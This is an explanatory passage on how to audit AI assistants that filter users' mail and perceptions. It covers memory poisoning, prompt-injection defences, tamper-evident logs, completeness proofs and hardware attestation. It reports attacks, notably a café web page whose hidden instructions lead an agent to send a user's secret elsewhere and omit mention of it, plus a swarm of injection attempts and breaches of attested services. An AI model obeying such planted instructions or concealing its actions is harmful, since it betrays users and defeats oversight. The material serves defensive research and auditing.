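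In the morning mail example, memory poisoning changes the user's context, u, and leaves the 40 messages unchanged. If a cooker manufacturer had planted itself in the assistant's memory as the authority on kitchen safety, the assistant might give less weight to a regulator's warning about the manufacturer's products. Microsoft describes a similar hypothetical case in which a parent asks whether a game is safe for an eight-year-old, and the assistant, relying on the game's publisher, doesn't mention the unmoderated chat.

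Users can review their saved memories and delete suspicious ones, but only if they think to do so. Assistants could ask for confirmation before saving any preference that arrived through a link.

### What the defences cost

Published success rates for defences deserve some scepticism. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to break its own rules. In the original tests of most of these defences, attackers almost never succeeded. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

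**Adversarial training** adds attacked inputs, labelled with the right answers, to a model's training data. In 2017, Madry and colleagues measured its effect on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Accuracy under a strong attack rose from almost nothing to about 46%, while accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 95% to 87%. Training also took several times as much computation, because the software had to construct a new attack for each example at every step. Developers now train language models similarly against prompt injections. Newer Gemini models resist the swarm better than older ones, but the results don't separate the effect of this training from that of greater general ability.

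**Separating instructions from data** can mean training a model to ignore commands in marked-off text, or designing the system so that such commands can't do much. CaMeL takes the second approach. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan, while another reads the untrusted text but can't use any tools. Debenedetti and colleagues, who designed CaMeL, report that it completed 77% of the tasks in a standard benchmark, compared with 84% for an undefended assistant.

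This protects actions better than it protects judgements. Some model still has to read the recall notice to decide whether it matters, and whatever else that model reads can influence the decision. An assistant could judge each message separately, so that hidden text in a newsletter can't affect how it judges the notice. But the assistant knows that the user owns the cooker only from a receipt in the same mailbox, and strict separation would prevent it from connecting the two. Separation also does little against the summarise buttons, because the planted request arrives in the same box as the user's own instructions.

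**Input transformation** is meant to destroy the attack before it reaches the model, for example by compressing or blurring the picture. Jia and colleagues tested six such methods on six commercial models, with 100 pairs of pictures for each. Without a defence, their attack succeeded 85.5% of the time. JPEG compression lowered this only to 80.3%, and the best method, a neural network that cleans up pictures, lowered it to 58.7%. Blurring also makes small print, such as the model number on a cooker, harder to read.

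Li and colleagues tested a defense against malicious text in a scene. Their software finds writing, has a language model score how much it resembles a malicious instruction, and blurs anything that scores above 0.7. In the stairs scenario, this cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 15% against Qwen3-VL-235B and from 62% to 23% against Claude Sonnet. They describe the loss of useful detail as limited. However, a "Do not enter" sign is also an instruction, and a filter that blurred one would cause the kind of omission it should prevent.

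Audio is harder to clean. Chen and colleagues found that four kinds of distortion barely helped tell altered clips from normal ones. Asking the model to check its own answer caught 28% of attacks. Inspecting the model's attention to different parts of the input caught 93%, but only 69% once the attackers adjusted their clips to evade this check.

**Randomised smoothing** is unusual in offering a mathematical guarantee. The software makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, has the model classify them all, and reports the most common answer. Changing the original slightly shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly, which can't change many of the votes. Let σ be the strength of the noise, pA the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, and pB the probability of the runner-up. No change smaller than R can then alter the result:

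R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It gives about 1.28 for 0.9 and about −1.28 for 0.1. With σ = 0.5, R is therefore 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. In practice, the software estimates the two probabilities from a sample and uses cautious bounds, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

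This radius is small. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Turning one black pixel white changes three values by 1 each, so the size is √3, or about 1.73, which is outside the guarantee. Jia and colleagues allowed changes of size up to about 24.

Guaranteeing this bound also lowers accuracy and takes a lot of computation. When Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the bound in 2019, they tested it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With σ = 0.5, their model classified 57% of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with about 76% for a standard model of the same design. Certifying one picture took 100,000 noisy copies.

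Even a much larger radius would not cover changes of meaning, because the certificate measures how much the pixels change. A printed sentence by the stairs alters thousands of pixels and falls far outside any practical radius. But a decimal point on a medicine label may be only a few faint pixels, and a certificate could guarantee that the model gives the same answer with or without it. The certificate guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so if the model misreads the original picture, it will give the same wrong answer for every altered version within the radius. The method also needs a fixed list of possible answers to vote on, which a written summary doesn't have.

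### Can a filter recognise manipulation?

Some manipulative messages rely only on persuasive writing aimed at the user, with no hidden instructions or altered pixels. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that recognising such a message takes about as much skill as writing one. He was answering a question from another researcher, Wei Dai, in the comments on his short story *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021).

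Suppose an attacker's AI drafts many messages to Christiano, predicts how he would react to each, and sends the one most likely to cause him to make a mistake. An equally capable assistant can make the same prediction when the message arrives and warn him or withhold the message. Christiano presented this as his current view and didn't claim to have proved it.

Dai was thinking of a harder case, where the attacker imitates a normal conversation about philosophy but chooses every remark to lead towards one conclusion. An assistant that can't settle the philosophical question may be unable to tell this from honest persuasion. Christiano accepted that the attacker could have an advantage, because it has seen its rejected drafts, while the assistant sees only the final message. He expected the assistant to notice after a few messages that the errors kept pointing the same way, but that wouldn't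 help much against a scam that needs only one message. Christiano also suggested making senders put down deposits or accept legal liability, so that failed attempts would cost them money.

The swarm experiment is a partial test, since it used planted instructions rather than persuasion. The table shows the number of scenarios, out of 100, in which each model resisted an attacker who had 150 attempts.

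| Model under attack | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73 | 34 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 87 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 5 |

As the argument would predict, Gemini 3.8 Flash did much worse against the stronger attacker. But both Gemini models also lost some scenarios to equally skilled attackers built on the same model, since an attacker with 150 attempts needs only one success. Skill at attacking doesn't guarantee resistance either. Kimi K3 scored higher than Gemini 3.8 Flash on a test of hacking ability, 32% to 22%, yet it lost almost every scenario.

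This is a problem for a filter that is weaker than its attacker, which may well be the normal situation. A phone or a pair of glasses can run only a small model by itself, while a scammer can rent a large one. Branwen's guardian angel would need regular upgrades to keep up. It could pass doubtful messages to a stronger model, but then another company might be able to read the user's mail.

Even a weak filter can make attacks take more effort. Gemini 4 Argon survived 87 scenarios when the strongest attacker had 150 attempts and 66 when it had 320, so it helps to limit how often a stranger can try and to hide the results from them. Some decisions don't need a model's judgement. An assistant could have a fixed rule, outside the model, that it always shows messages with a valid signature from a product-safety regulator. Nothing in the other 39 messages could then stop the assistant from showing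 a signed recall notice.

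## Tamper-evident logs and proofs that no item was withheld

A rule that the assistant must always show signed recall notices helps only if someone can check that the assistant followed it. Checking requires a record of what arrived and what happened to it. The operator normally keeps such records, so the user also needs to know that nobody has edited them. A tamper-evident log is a record that people can add entries to, but in which any change to or removal of an existing entry can be detected.

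### One hash for a whole log

Suppose the assistant has logged eight entries, one for each of the morning's first eight messages. A Merkle tree condenses them into a single hash, called the root. The software hashes each entry to get h1 to h8, joins these hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the pairing and hashing until only the root is left.

```
                  root
             /            \
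        h1234              h5678
       /     \            /     \
    h12       h34      h56       h78
   /   \     /   \    /   \     /   \
  h1   h2   h3   h4  h5   h6   h7   h8
```

Changing any entry changes every hash above it, including the root. An operator who signs the root therefore commits to all eight entries and their order.

**An inclusion proof** shows that one entry belongs to the tree. If the fourth entry is about the recall notice, a user who has that entry and the signed root needs three more hashes to check it: h3, h12 and h5678. The user's software hashes the entry to get h4, combines it with h3 to get h34, combines h34 with h12 to get h1234, and combines h1234 with h5678. If the result matches the signed root, the entry is in the log. For a log with a million entries, the proof needs only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

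**A consistency proof** shows that a later log extends an earlier one. Suppose the user saved the root when the log had six entries, so the old root was the hash of h1234 and h56. The operator sends h1234, h56 and h78. The user's software recomputes the old root from the first two hashes and the new root from all three. If the operator had deleted the fourth entry in the meantime, h1234 would have changed, and no set of hashes would produce both roots.

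*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, defines both proofs for logs of any length. It also puts one byte in front of each entry and a different byte in front of each pair of hashes before hashing them. Without these bytes, someone could pass off the joined hashes h3 and h4 as an entry.

### Split views and witnesses

The consistency proof doesn't help if two people never compare roots. In a split-view attack, an operator shows different logs to different people. The user with the pressure cooker might get a log of 39 messages with no recall notice, while an auditor gets a log of 40 that records that the notice was shown. Each log passes every check, so neither reader sees anything wrong.

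An independent witness can expose an operator that shows different users different versions of the log. Whenever the log grows, the operator sends the witness the new signed root, with a consistency proof from the last root the witness signed. The witness signs the new root if the proof is valid. It stores only one root per log, so it costs little to run. The user's software accepts a root only if enough witnesses have signed it.

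Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* adds such a log to a public service for looking up people's encryption keys, in under 500 lines of code. The software requires signatures from two of three witnesses, so at least one witness would have to sign both of any two conflicting logs, which an honest witness refuses to do. But one of the three belongs to Geomys, Valsorda's organisation, which also runs the keyserver. If Geomys signed both logs, it could get the second signature for each from a different witness, and neither of those witnesses would see a conflict. For a filter, the signature of the operator's own witness shouldn't count toward the required number.

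If users accept a log signed by any three of ten witnesses, an operator can get three witnesses to sign one version and three others to sign a different one. Valsorda notes that those who inspect the log would then need signatures from at least eight of the ten, since any eight must include at least one of the user's three.

Witnesses don't judge the content of log entries, a task that Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* assigns to other checkers who know the particular kind of log. It reports 15 deployed ArmoredWitness devices, which are small machines built for witnessing. A single team at Google backs the whole network and has its reputation at stake in all 15, so the number of devices overstates their independence.

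### The precedent of Certificate Transparency

Certificate Transparency, the best-known working example, protects web browsing. A website identifies itself with a certificate from a certification authority, but a careless or hacked authority can issue one to an impostor. Authorities submit their certificates to public logs, and each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to include the certificate within a set time. Browsers such as Chrome and Safari reject certificates without these timestamps. Site owners, or services acting for them, check new log entries for certificates the owners never requested. In September 2015, Google found one for google.com that Symantec's Thawte brand had issued without authorisation.

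The timestamp is only a promise, and Laurie and colleagues calculate that an impostor may be able to use a bad certificate for up to twice the permitted delay before anyone can find it. They also acknowledge that a split view defeats their checks, so browsers have to treat each log as a trusted third party. A newer design in *Merkle Tree Certificate Post-Quantum PKI for Kubernetes and Cloud-Native 5G/B5G Core* (2026) addresses both problems by putting an inclusion proof in every certificate and having cosigners check consistency before they sign.

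This precedent transfers only partly to perception filters. Certificate Transparency works because browsers reject unlogged certificates. A phone could similarly refuse to display any message that the assistant delivers without a log entry, which would force the operator to log everything it shows. But the phone never has to display a withheld message, so this rule gives the operator no reason to log it. Google also knew which certificates it had ordered for google.com, whereas the user doesn't know that the manufacturer sent a recall notice.

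### What a filter would have to log

The closest published format is *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026), an October draft for recording when an AI service refuses to generate something. The service must log each request before any safety check begins, storing a hash of the request instead of its text. It must later log exactly one outcome: refused, generated or failed. An auditor can then check that the number of requests equals the number of outcomes.

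An email assistant could do the same with arrivals. On the morning in question, 40 arrivals should match six messages shown, 34 withheld and no failures. To let someone reconstruct a decision later, the log would need roughly this:

| Entry | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival, logged before the model reads the message | Message 22, its hash, 7:42 a.m. | Whether the notice reached the filter |
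| Model and software version | Hashes of the model file and its instructions | Whether the operator changed them between two decisions |
| Policy version | Hash of the rules in force | Which rules the filter should have followed |
| User's context | Hashes of the contacts list, saved memories and receipt | Whether a planted memory could have played a part |
| Output | Hash of the six messages as delivered | Whether another app changed them afterwards |
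| Each withheld message, with the reason | Message 22, "advertising" | Whether the filter misjudged it |

The recorded reason is the least reliable entry. A model that mistakes the notice for advertising will record "advertising", but a secretly steered model can record the same word. The recorded software version is also only the operator's claim until hardware confirms it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers of AI agents record more, including plans the agent rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. It also recommends an interface that lets end users inspect what the agent did for them.

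Matching totals do not prove that the log is complete. If the operator deletes the records of the recall notice's arrival and outcome, the remaining 39 arrivals still match the 39 outcomes. A root signed by witnesses before the deletion would expose it, but nothing in the log would reveal an arrival that the operator never recorded. Kamimura acknowledges both problems and knows of no implementation outside the organisation that published the draft.

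Entries can also go missing by accident, so a gap in a badly built log is weak evidence of bad faith. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) measured how many records were lost when several processes wrote to the same log at once. With two writers, 9.66% of records disappeared without an error message, and with eight writers the loss was 31.32%.

*No Decision Without a Record* (2026) argues that a component that approves or blocks an AI agent's actions shouldn't decide anything it can't record. Several published designs instead let the system keep running when logging fails. For an email assistant, withholding a message is the action that needs a record, so if the log is down, the assistant should show every message. The user would have a cluttered inbox but wouldn't miss a recall notice.

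### Keeping the log private

A log of somebody's mail is sensitive, and replacing messages with hashes doesn't fully solve this. For example, a cooker manufacturer may have sent the same recall notice to thousands of customers. Anyone with a copy can hash it, look for that hash in another person's log, and learn that this person owns the cooker. Kamimura suggests countering such guessing by restricting who can search the log and how often, and by deleting old records.

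A stronger fix is to add a long random number to each message before hashing it and keep that number on the user's device. Without the number, nobody can test a guess. In a dispute, the user can reveal one message and its number without revealing the other 39. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) gets a similar result by encrypting the log's contents and disclosing single entries when needed.

Valsorda's service has to let strangers look people up by email address, so it uses a verifiable random function instead of random numbers known only to each user. This function is a kind of hash that only the holder of a secret key can compute but anyone can check. It also helps with deletion requests, because although the server can't remove a person's entries from the log, it can stop giving out the value that links those entries to that person.

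Times and totals still reveal patterns, such as when a user gets most of their mail. Witnesses need only the root, though, so the entries can stay on the user's device. An operator with many users could also combine the users' roots into one tree and have witnesses sign only its root.

### Events that nobody recorded

A log can be incomplete even if it is perfectly protected against tampering, as can a filter's signed record of its own edits. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves this by comparing possible worlds. Suppose the log contains 39 messages. Either only 39 arrived, or 40 arrived and the operator never logged one of them, a recall notice. The entries, signatures and roots are identical in both cases, so any rule that reads only the log must give the same result in both. A rule that never produces a false statement therefore can't certify that the log is complete.

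Comparing a log with a second, independent record can reveal missing entries. Zhao cites a test in which Dai and colleagues (2026) planted 28 omissions and false entries in logs that agent software kept about itself. A hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the previous one, flagged none of them, but a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

Proving such a log incomplete is much easier than proving it complete. One message that verifiably arrived but isn't in the log contradicts the operator's claim that the log is complete. Supporting that claim requires an independent record that would have included every message. A mismatch between records may not show who caused it. In Zhao's constructed example, an agent's signed log lists three outgoing emails while the company's mail gateway lists four, but a person could have sent the fourth from the same account.

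A sender could also hold part of the second record. *Accountability of Things* (2023) describes a logging scheme for smart devices in which the other party to an interaction gets a receipt proving that an independent notary recorded it. The cooker manufacturer could ask for a receipt for each recall notice and follow up by post if none came. Spammers could use receipts to confirm that an address is in use, so the assistant would have to limit who gets them.

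### Proving that nothing is missing from a list

With an independent list of arrivals, the assistant can prove that it hasn't skipped anything. Suppose a mail server that the operator doesn't control receives the 40 messages first. It sorts them by sender's address, builds a Merkle tree over the sorted list, and signs the root and the total before the assistant sees any of them. Three neighbouring entries are:

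- **21:** pharmacy@…
- **22:** recalls@…, the cooker manufacturer
- **23:** school@…

Next, the user's software checks whether anything came from the manufacturer. If nothing had, the pharmacy and the school would be next to each other, at positions 21 and 22. The assistant could prove this with an inclusion proof for each, because the path from an entry to the root also fixes its position. The entries are in alphabetical order, so "recalls" would have to come between "pharmacy" and "school", and nothing can lie between adjacent positions. IETF's *CoMETRE* (2023), a draft internet standard, calls this type of evidence a proof of non-inclusion. Here the two entries are at 21 and 23, so the assistant can't produce one.

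The same method can prove that the assistant has passed on everything from one of the user's contacts. The proof includes all of that person's messages and the entries immediately before and after them.

For a hash tree of 40 items, each inclusion proof needs at most six hashes. Sending the user's device all 40 item hashes would be just as easy, since they take up only 1,280 bytes. Hash trees save more on long lists, such as a shop's catalogue. For email, the server could instead number the messages and sign the last number, and the user's software would check that the assistant accounts for every number from 1 to 40.

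The tree also has to be sorted correctly. If the server put the recall notice at position 3, the pharmacy and the school would be adjacent, and the false proof would pass. Someone has to check the order of the whole list at least occasionally.

The sorting also has to use something that software can determine without judgement, such as the sender or date. This works for the rule that the assistant must show anything from a contact, but not for the rule about safety notices for products the user owns, because somebody first has to decide what counts as a safety notice. Senders could label their own messages, but scammers would use the same label.

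Even established logs don't yet offer efficient completeness proofs. Valsorda points out that the log behind the Go programming language can prove that it contains a particular version of a package, but can't efficiently prove that a list of versions is complete. He expected an index that fixes this to be ready by the end of 2026.

### Where an independent list can come from

An independent list isn't always easy to get. In Gmail, Google both receives the mail and runs the AI Inbox, so a list signed by Google's mail server would come from the company being checked. A forwarding service run by another company could provide an independent list, but that company would learn who writes to the user.

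For recalls, a safety regulator could publish a signed, numbered list of every notice. The user's device could download the whole list and compare it with receipts stored on the device, so the regulator wouldn't learn what the user owns. This would reveal a missing notice even if the manufacturer never sent it. But few things people care about have an official list. For example, nobody can produce a complete list of web pages relevant to a medical question. An assistant can also account for all 40 messages and still leave the cooker's model number out of a summary, and detecting that omission takes a different kind of check.

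In the physical world, no sender commits to a list of the objects in a street before a person walks down it. The nearest substitute would be a camera in a pair of glasses that numbers and hashes its raw frames (108,000 an hour at 30 frames per second) before other software alters them. The record could prove that no frame was missing, and someone could later compare a raw frame with what the wearer saw. But the record would not list the objects in each frame, so a person or another model would still have to notice that a warning sign had disappeared. The glasses would also have to keep hours of video of passers-by.

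### Random inspections

A complete log shows that the assistant withheld 34 messages, but not whether it was right to. Instead of reading all 34, the user could inspect a random sample. If n messages were withheld, d of them wrongly, and the user inspects k, the chance of finding at least one mistake is:

1 − C(n−d, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k messages from n, and C(n−d, k) is the number of ways to choose k that include none of the d mistakes. With 34 withheld messages, one mistake and five inspections, the chance of missing the mistake is 29/34. The chance of finding it is therefore about 15%. If three of the 34 were mistakes, the chance of finding at least one would be about 39%.

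Random inspection is more likely to find a mistake when the mistake is repeated. If the assistant wrongly withholds one of 34 messages every day, and the user inspects five at random each day, the chance of finding at least one mistake in ten days is 1 − (29/34)^10, or about 80%. The chance is the same if ten users in this situation each inspect five messages on a single day. To have a 90% chance of finding a single mistake on the first day, a user would have to read 31 of the 34 messages. Random inspection is therefore much better at exposing an operator who hides a manufacturer's recalls from all its users than at protecting one user from an exploding lid.

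The calculation assumes that the log is complete, that the assistant can't predict the sample, and that the inspector recognises a mistake when they see it. The operator should therefore commit to the full list before the user's device chooses which messages to sample. If the operator knew the choice in advance, it could keep the recall notice out of the sample.

Software could also narrow the search. If a keyword filter picked out seven withheld messages that mention safety, and the recall notice was among them, inspecting five of the seven at random would find it 71% of the time. But the filter would miss a notice that didn't use the expected words.

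### Accountable disclosure in confidential AI

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi et al., November 2026) puts several of these ideas into a working AI service called CORDE. It addresses the opposite problem, in which data leaves a system without the user's knowledge. An AI agent with access to private information often has to send some of it out, for example in a web search. CORDE allows this only after the agent has entered the exact contents, the recipient and the reason in a record the user can inspect.

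The agent and the log run in separate trusted execution environments, which are hardware-isolated parts of a processor meant to keep even the machine's owner from reading or changing what runs inside. Before the agent sends anything, its software submits the record to the log. The log gives the record the next number in that user's series, stores it and confirms this. The software sends the data only after it receives that confirmation.

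To read the log, the user's software sends it a fresh random number. The log signs this random number together with n, the sequence number of the user's latest record. The software then checks that it has every record from 1 to n, and a missing record causes an error. The random number prevents the operator from replaying an old answer. The user also checks that the log they are reading has the same public key as the log the agent writes to. This rules out a split view, in which the operator runs two genuine logs, has the agent write to one, and shows the user the other.

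In a demonstration, a user gave the agent a secret and later asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained hidden instructions to send the secret to another address without mentioning it. The agent obeyed and replied with only the opening hours. CORDE didn't stop the leak, but the user could find the secret in the record of the outgoing request.

This raised the average time over 723 test tasks by 0.44%, from 153.66 to 154.34 seconds. All 13,402 requests that the outside services received matched a record in the log. The model completed only 13% of the tasks, with or without CORDE, so the test is better evidence of logging's overhead than of how well CORDE would work with a capable agent.

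The design depends on the hardware and on someone having reviewed the software. Shiina and colleagues suggest publishing the expected software versions in a separate public log. They also assume that the operator will not cheat when users could detect it, so the design gives little protection if nobody reads the records. If a crash destroys too much of the log's protected state, users get an error instead of their history.

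CORDE can require a record because outgoing data has to pass through a few known exits. A withheld message never reaches an exit, so a filter would need to start the record when the message arrives. The software could number each message before the model reads it, and deliver the morning's selection only once the log has an outcome for all 40. The assistant could then no longer lose the recall notice without leaving a record. It could still label the notice "advertising" and withhold it, and the user would find out only by looking at the log.

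## Hardware attestation of the software that ran

Attestation is a statement, signed by hardware, that identifies the software a machine loaded. It can expose an operator who records the hash of one model in a log and then runs another. CORDE depends on attestation, as do several AI services that already read people's messages. It mainly supports intended software, one of the four properties that a user needs.

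The signing hardware is part of a trusted execution environment. Intel's current version for servers is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Both can protect a whole virtual machine (a computer imitated in software) from whoever owns the physical computer it runs on. Nvidia has a similar mode for the graphics processors (GPUs) that run large models.

### How a phone checks a distant server

Suppose the assistant runs in a data centre, and the user's phone is about to send it the morning's 40 messages. The phone first checks the server through a process called remote attestation, which has four steps. Each step depends on assumptions.

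**Measuring the software.** As the server starts, each program hashes the next one before handing over control. The firmware hashes the operating system, the operating system hashes the assistant's program, and that program hashes the model file. A protected register, R, combines the results:

new R = H(old R, H(component))

H is the hash function. Software can add to the register but can't set it to a value of its choice, so if the operator swaps the model, the final R changes and nothing loaded later can change it back. Only the hardware can measure the first program, so the user has to trust that the chip's maker built that part correctly. R covers only what the designers chose to hash. If the assistant reads its instructions from a file that isn't hashed, the operator can rewrite them without changing R.

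**Signing the result.** The phone sends the server a fresh random number. The processor signs a report containing R, the hash of a public key that the server has just created, and the phone's random number. As in CORDE, the random number prevents replays, so the server can't reuse a report from before the model swap. The phone checks the signature using a certificate from the chip's maker. This assumes that the maker certified only genuine chips and that nobody has extracted a signing key from any of them. Anyone with one extracted key could sign reports for software that never ran.

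The phone looks for R, the hash of the software that ran, in a list of approved releases. A match means little unless someone has inspected the release. If the operator publishes source code, an inspector also has to compile it and check that it produces the same hash. The list should be in a public log with independent witnesses to guard against split views, in which different users are shown different lists.

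**Sending the messages.** The phone encrypts the 40 messages with the public key from the report. Only the protected machine should have the matching secret key, so nobody along the way can read the messages or change them unnoticed. The phone must also wait for the check to succeed before sending them. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes a gate, TLSLatch, that enforces this. The two computers can start setting up their encrypted connection, but the gate holds back the client's data until it has verified a report for that particular connection, and discards the data if the check fails.

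A successful check shows what software the server loaded, but an attacker could still have used a bug to take over a running program since then.

### Services that already use attestation

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a service, introduced in 2024, for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. The phone encrypts each request only to servers whose software measurements match a release in a public, append-only log. Apple committed to publishing the software image of every release within 90 days of its log entry, so a bad release could run for up to 90 days before outsiders saw its contents. Researchers can compare the published image with the log and run a slightly modified copy in a simulated server on a Mac. The images include the operating system, applications and other executables, but Apple doesn't list the model's weights among their contents.

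Outsiders can't inspect the hardware in the same way. Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components, seals the server with a tamper switch, and checks it again in the data centre. Users have to rely on an observer from outside Apple who monitors the process.

Apple also tries to prevent anyone from singling out a user. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address, and the software that assigns requests to servers doesn't receive the sender's identity. Apple designed this for privacy, but it also helps with integrity. An operator that wanted to hide the recall notice from one customer would find it hard to route that customer's mail to a doctored server. However, the mail contains the customer's name, so a model could still treat that person differently.

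In June 2026, Apple extended the service to Google's data centres, where it runs on Intel processors with TDX and Nvidia GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says Apple keeps control of the software and its devices will trust only software it has approved. For any component that could leak user data if compromised, attestation depends on at least two independent vendors rather than on one chip maker's signature. An append-only ledger lists all the Google hardware in the fleet. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) adds that Apple and Google built an open-source version of the software that hosts the virtual machines, so outsiders can inspect that too. Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections over a summer preview.

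*Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes Google's own service. The phone checks a front-end server, which runs in an AMD trusted execution environment. That server checks the next one, and so on to the machines that run the Gemini model, so the phone relies on checks it doesn't make itself. The servers compare each other's measurements with internal reference values. Google publishes hashes of the server programs in a ledger before those programs handle traffic. An outsider can see when a program changes, but a hash alone doesn't reveal what the program does.

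Outsiders had to rely on an auditor for that. Google says an external reviewer, the security firm NCC Group, confirmed that the design met strict privacy and security guidelines. In November 2025, Google still only planned to let independent experts inspect the attestation evidence. It described such inspection as a way to reduce the threat of "undiscoverable modification of the system".

Meta's Private Processing can summarise a user's unread WhatsApp messages, which makes it a perception filter. In the design Meta announced in 2025, the phone compared the server's measurements with a ledger kept by another company. Meta also said at the time that it would let researchers examine the software images. NCC Group reviewed this service too, but the most serious public finding came from independent researchers who examined how such services connect phones to servers.

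OpenAI and Anthropic are at an earlier stage. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference, meaning AI processing that even the provider can't observe. Both companies had already published white papers on the subject. People who get news summaries from ChatGPT or Claude generally can't yet check which model wrote them.

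### Bugs and bypasses

Smaller companies have sold attested AI services for longer, and their record shows that these services can fail even when the hardware works properly. In autumn 2026, the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to many AI providers and watched for anyone who used them. OpenRouter, a marketplace that distributes prompts among providers, then disconnected three companies. One was apparently Phala, which sells only attested services. Miller reports that the breached Phala server had been running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection.

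At another provider, NEAR AI, the protection was on, but the software inside it was vulnerable. NEAR ran its models with SGLang, an open-source program. One of SGLang's administrative functions could turn incoming data into running code, and NEAR had never set the password meant to guard such functions. Between November 6 and 8, an attacker reached an administrative function through a second bug and ran malicious code. The software's measurements would have matched because the approved version had loaded.

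Volunteers had inspected every NEAR release since July. In August they noted the missing password, but they overlooked the function that could run code and the bug that let outsiders reach it. Miller knows of only one professional audit, from 2025, of the software underlying these services.

Venice, which resells such services, had a flaw that is closer to the problem of a dishonest filter. The key for encrypting the model's answer travelled outside the encrypted part of the request, and Venice's server rewrote it each time. An insider could have substituted another key and read the answers. KTibow, the researcher who found this, also reported that Venice or Phala could insert a request to repeat the whole conversation. An intermediary that can do this could presumably also insert an instruction to omit something. Four volunteer reviews, including one by Miller, had missed the flaw with the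 key.

### Attesting a whole agent

An assistant's behaviour depends on its model, instructions, tools and add-on files, which may come from different companies. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that covers more of these parts than an ordinary attestation report does.

Hashing a large model again for every request would be slow, so Omega does the work in stages. It measures its own core software at startup and verifies the GPU. The user's first check covers this platform, and the processor's signed report includes a hash of the GPU's report, which ties the two together. When the user first runs an agent, Omega measures the agent's code, the model, any add-on weights and the agent's policy, and keeps those hashes in protected memory. For each later request, it measures only the input, the user's policy and the result.

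The result then comes with a report that combines all these hashes. For the morning's mail, one signed statement would cover the 40 messages, the filtering policy, the model, and the list of six. In the notation V = F(S, P, u), it would show which F, S and P were used to produce this V. The operator couldn't later claim to have used a different model or policy, but the statement wouldn't show that the list was right.

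Omega also restricts which tools an agent may use and which other agents it may contact, and the agent can't change the software that enforces these rules. The rules could stop an assistant from emailing an advertiser, but they can't force it to show the recall notice. Bodea and colleagues don't defend against physical attacks or against side channels, which leak secrets through timing and similar clues. They also assume that a component behaves as intended once its hash has matched.

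How much do such checks help? Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, simulated agents from different organisations that exchange requests. They tested 14 attacks on five models, usually with 75 trials per attack. Without defences, 43% of attacks failed. With identity checks, certificates, attestation and limits on tool use all switched on, 84% failed, and ordinary tasks succeeded about as often as before. The attestation step compares the agent's model, tools and instructions with approved versions, and its effect varied greatly by attack:

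| Attack | Stopped without attestation | Stopped with attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Someone swaps the model | 0% | 100% |
| Someone replaces a tool with a tampered version | 81% | 100% |
| Someone rewrites the agent's instructions | 27% | 100% |
| Someone hides instructions in data that the agent reads | 52% | 52% |

The swapped model went unnoticed every time because it performed its task. Prompt injection changes none of the measured parts, so attestation can't detect it.

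The scores of 100% are weak evidence about real hardware because the whole simulation ran in one program. That program compared the approved settings with the actual ones, and nobody tried to falsify the comparison. In the software that Nguyen and Husain released for general use, the computer that runs the agent also sends the report, and they acknowledge that a compromised computer could send a false one. ATI would need something like Omega's hardware reports to protect a user against a dishonest operator.

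### Physical attacks on the hardware

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted an attestation key from an Intel server that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. They needed physical access, control of the server's operating system, and less than $1,000 worth of equipment, much of it second-hand.

The attack works because these servers always produce the same encrypted result when the same data is written to the same memory address. Chuang and colleagues inserted a circuit board between the processor and a memory module, and recorded the encrypted traffic while Intel's software produced a signature. To produce it, the software looked up entries in a table, and bits of the secret key determined which ones. The attackers had worked out what each entry looked like when encrypted, so they could tell which ones the software had looked up and reconstruct the key.

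With the key, the researchers could sign a report on any computer, for any software. They also presented another computer's Nvidia report as their own, and ran an unprotected chatbot interface that still passed both companies' checks. On AMD's newest server processors, they extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine.

Neither Intel nor AMD offered a fix. Intel repeats in *TEE.fail* (2025) that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD says the same in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and plans no mitigation. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has said that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update.

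TEE.fail only reads the memory. Attacks that alter its contents are more dangerous for a filter because they can change what the software does. KU Leuven announced one such attack, Battering RAM, which used a module costing less than 50 euros. It worked only on DDR4, an older type of memory, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

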